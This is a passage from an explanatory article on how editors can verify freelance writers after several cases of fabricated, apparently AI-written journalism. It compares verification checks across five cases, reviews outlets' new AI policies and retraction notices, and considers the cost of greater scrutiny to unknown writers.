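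Checking that the payment details match the byline takes almost no extra work, because the accounts department needs those details anyway. Wired and the Mississippi Free Press both saw the mismatch only after publication. If they had asked for the details when they commissioned the articles, they would have become suspicious before the articles ran. Tobitt reports that Blanchard's requests for unusual payment had raised suspicions elsewhere too.

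An editor who finds a mismatch should ask the writer about it rather than make an accusation, because writers use pen names, change their names when they marry and send invoices through companies, and PayPal is an ordinary way to pay people abroad. The check would not catch a fraudster who invents interviews under their own legal name.

### The checks and the five cases

In the table, "caught" means the check gave somebody strong evidence against the writer. The entries about what would have happened are judgements that assume an editor did the check properly.

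| Check | Goldiee | Blanchard | Robson | False Caroline Williams | Mississippi Free Press columnist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking about clips | Caught at The Local | Caught, by Mike's account | Caught when Türkiye Today asked Perreaux | Would have failed, because the clips were genuine | Caught after publication, through another editor |
| Video call or meeting | Added to the evidence when she switched to phone | Might have caught | Caught when he refused | Would probably have caught | Might have caught |
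| Searching for places and people | Would have raised doubts about several articles | Caught at Dispatch | Unknown | Would have failed | Unlikely to help with an opinion column |
| Contacting sources | Caught at The Local | Would have caught at Wired | Unknown | Would have failed, unless the editor asked how the interviews took place | Unlikely to help |
| Annotated draft | Would probably have caught | Would probably have caught | Unknown | Might have exposed the two copied quotations | Unlikely to help |
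| Matching payment details | No outlet has reported a mismatch | Caught at Wired after publication | Unknown | Science paid the impostor | Caught after publication |
| Warning from someone else | Caught at several outlets after November 2025 | Prompted removals | Prompted removals | Caught after publication | Came too late |

A conversation is the only check that helped or might have helped in all five cases. Fact-checking, which Hune-Brown calls the most obvious remedy, would probably have missed the false Williams. Even a magazine with excellent fact-checkers therefore needs a way to verify who its writers are.

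Running every check on every pitch would waste time. Fifteen-minute calls with all of the roughly 300 people who answered Steve Dinneen's request would have taken about 75 hours, compared with two and a half hours for the ten most promising. An editor can search for names first, call only the people they are seriously considering commissioning, and check the sources once there is a draft.

The check in the last row of the table depends on editors telling each other what they find. A public warning from the editor who had already seen through the Mississippi columnist might have saved Kevin Edwards the trouble. But a mistaken warning could ruin an honest beginner, so warnings should include only facts that others can check, such as a named source's denial or a forged clip.

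### Rules adopted since

The Local announced its AI policy about a week after publishing its investigation. The policy requires stories to be written by humans and fact-checked, and it also covers photographs and illustrations. Staff may occasionally use AI for tasks such as transcription and data analysis if a person verifies the results.

Hune-Brown told Nuñez that the magazine had also toughened its fact-checking. Stricter checking will probably do more than the new contract clause, since Goldiee's contract with the Scottish law journal did not stop her.

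Undark has had a similar experience with promises. For about a year, anyone using its submission form has had to tick a box confirming that they have read and understood its AI policy, which forbids text "generated or line-edited" by AI in both pitches and drafts. "It hasn't mattered," Tom Zeller Jr. writes in Columbia Journalism Review. The box may have deterred some people Zeller never heard from, but a dishonest sender can tick it without the effort a call would take, and many AI-written submissions evidently still arrive.

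In May 2026 The New York Times emailed its freelancers to remind them that they may not submit anything that generative AI has "generated, modified or enhanced", Harrison Dupré reports in Futurism. A reminder may help with writers like Alex Preston, who had a reputation to lose and an editor who knew him. Crikey also promised clearer rules for new contributors after removing Jo Tarnawsky's articles.

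Ars Technica wrote a narrower rule after its reporter published false quotations. According to Tobitt, its journalists may no longer use AI to extract or summarise material that they then attribute to a named person, even as a paraphrase. The rule covers the step where the mistake happened, so a well-meaning reporter is more likely to recognise when it applies.

Other outlets have given fewer details. Business Insider's editor-in-chief told staff that it had "bolstered our verification protocols", and Wired has told readers only that it has taken steps to prevent a repeat. Keeping the details private may make the checks harder to evade, but it also means outsiders can't judge them. The Grind has been more specific, saying that its editors now vet new writers more carefully, check facts earlier and use detection software.

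The Mississippi Free Press could have clicked the links in the columnist's email signature in about a minute. It is now preparing a public AI policy and training its staff to recognise AI text.

### What outlets told their readers

When Outrider first removed Goldiee's article on climate change memes, the old address led to an error page, so readers could not tell whether the article had been false or the website was broken. Outrider later said in a note, which Tobitt quotes, that the article "did not meet Outrider's editorial standards" and that it regretted the error. The note at least acknowledged a mistake, but it didn't mention that a professor had denied being interviewed.

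The Local recorded the Guardian's first notice as "removed pending review", which suggested that readers might eventually hear the result. The later version cites "editorial standards reasons" but doesn't explain what the review found. SFGate similarly announced an internal investigation when it removed Blanchard's feature on Disneyland.

Notes about "standards" are safe for publishers, who may worry about accusing a named person of fraud without proof. They are much less useful to other editors, who can't tell from them whether the problem was an invented interview, a late correction or a badly written paragraph. Notes like these from PS and Wired had left other editors uninformed about Goldiee and Blanchard.

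A short notice can do better. Dwell used the word "retracted", mentioned an investigation and apologised to both its readers and the people cited in its article. Naked Politics said that it could not trace the experts in Blanchard's article and that their information was probably false or unverifiable. A reader who had relied on the article for mental health care advice would learn from this which part to distrust.

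Joshua King's apology in the Journal of the Law Society of Scotland went further, because he signed it and accepted that the journal had fallen below its own standards. He also called the fabrication probable, which shows how editors can be open with readers without claiming more than they can defend.

Wired's account was the most useful to other editors because it included the magazine's own mistakes, such as skipping the fact-check. But Wired published it about three months after removing the article and signed it "Wired management", so no individual took responsibility as King had.

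Policy Options published a separate explanation of its removal, in English and French, with Daniel Robson's name in the headline, so an editor who searches for him is likely to find the warning. At the Mississippi Free Press, Edwards separately told readers how the deception had worked and wrote that "the mistake was mine", but the note on the column's own page mentions only standards. Someone following an old link could easily miss the rest.

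Copies of an article can remain after one website removes it. Goldiee's list of Black Twitter slang went to dozens of small American newspapers, and each would have to take down its own version. The Chicago Sun-Times could delete the false reading list from its electronic edition, but not from the papers it had already delivered. Columbia Journalism Review links to an archived copy of the article that Science removed.

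Such copies can mislead readers who find them without a warning, but they are also evidence. Hune-Brown could test Goldiee's articles because most were still online, and an editor investigating the same writer later would have fewer to check. An outlet could keep the headline, byline and date on the original page, add a specific notice and list the people whose quotations it withdrew. It could send the same notice to every publication that received the article. It should also update the author page, since that is what the next editor finds. Business Insider replaced the author pages of 19 people with editor's notes, Tobitt writes, citing The Washington Post.

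### The cost to unknown writers

Hune-Brown and Jimmy Thomson of the National Observer both stopped issuing open calls after their encounters with false freelancers. Thomson told Krichel he was now far more sceptical of any writer he hadn't come across or who lacked a recommendation from a colleague he knew. This protects his readers and costs no money, but it puts honest writers whom no editor yet knows at a disadvantage.

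In a conversation that The Local republished, Hune-Brown said he would like two of every seven stories he assigned to go to new and emerging writers. At seven stories an issue and four issues a year, that would be eight openings a year. He hasn't given up on new writers, but he now looks for writers in other publications, which favours people who have already persuaded another editor. Writers from outside the prestigious journalism schools could once get in with a good pitch, and he built his own career that way.

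Some honest writers probably lost their chance in the original call for pitches. Hune-Brown had always tried to answer every thoughtful pitch, but when he returned to the remaining ones after weeks of investigating Goldiee, he saw signs of AI everywhere. He thought some were probably from promising young writers, but he couldn't face looking for them and closed his laptop. This loss is much harder to see than a retraction, because nobody can count the good stories an editor never reads.

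Other editors describe the same change. Brendan Maher of Nature told Columbia Journalism Review that he hated how the deception hurt junior people, because he now had to mistrust anyone new. Edwards called his own suspicion of new writers unfortunate but necessary. Neither editor has published figures, though, showing whether he now commissions fewer newcomers.

For the Reuters Institute's February 2026 report on AI and freelancing, Marina Adami heard from 45 freelancers and editors who answered a public request. Some blamed AI for lost work, some had more work than before and others had noticed no change. People with stronger feelings or more unusual experiences may be more likely to answer such a request, so these answers can't show what is happening to freelancers in general either. Adami warns that sceptical editors may rely more on past bylines and contacts, which would make it harder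 for beginners to get work. The decisions at The Local and the National Observer fit that warning.

Simple warning signs can also exclude the wrong people. Hune-Brown told Krichel that he is wary when a writer lives in a different country from the one where the story is set. That is sensible for a Toronto magazine that wants local knowledge, and it takes no time to apply. At an international publication, it would turn away migrants writing about home and reporters who travel for their work. It also relies on writers being honest about where they live, and Goldiee claimed to be in Toronto.

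Thomson would like a portal, perhaps run by the Canadian Association of Journalists, where journalists could verify their identity and then send pitches to editors. One check could serve many outlets. The portal could also stop someone from using Caroline Williams's name, if it checked documents properly and kept accounts secure.

The portal would not show whether an interview took place, and a verified badge could create its own trust cascade if editors took it as proof of good reporting. Thomson wants the portal to show that a pitch comes from "a real person who does real work", but a beginner may have no work to show. Requiring published clips would keep out the people whom open calls used to let in. Verifying identity alone and leaving each editor to judge the writer's ability would be fairer. The portal would also need funding, and a high membership fee would be another barrier.

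Hune-Brown has been meeting young writers for coffee before they pitch, and he suggests that writers introduce themselves to editors without a story to sell. The meetings take time and favour people who live nearby, but writers don't need to be well known to have one. An emailed introduction is much weaker evidence. Hune-Brown said Goldiee had sent one months before her first pitch.

A small paid assignment could test a newcomer more directly. Hune-Brown gave Nuñez the example of a reporter who sits through a school board meeting that isn't online and then questions a parent about it. An editor could send an unknown writer to such a meeting, pay for a short report and call the parent afterwards. The editor would learn whether the writer could find people and quote them accurately, and the writer wouldn't need clips. This would work best for local stories, and the magazine would have to pay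 for some reports that weren't good enough to publish.
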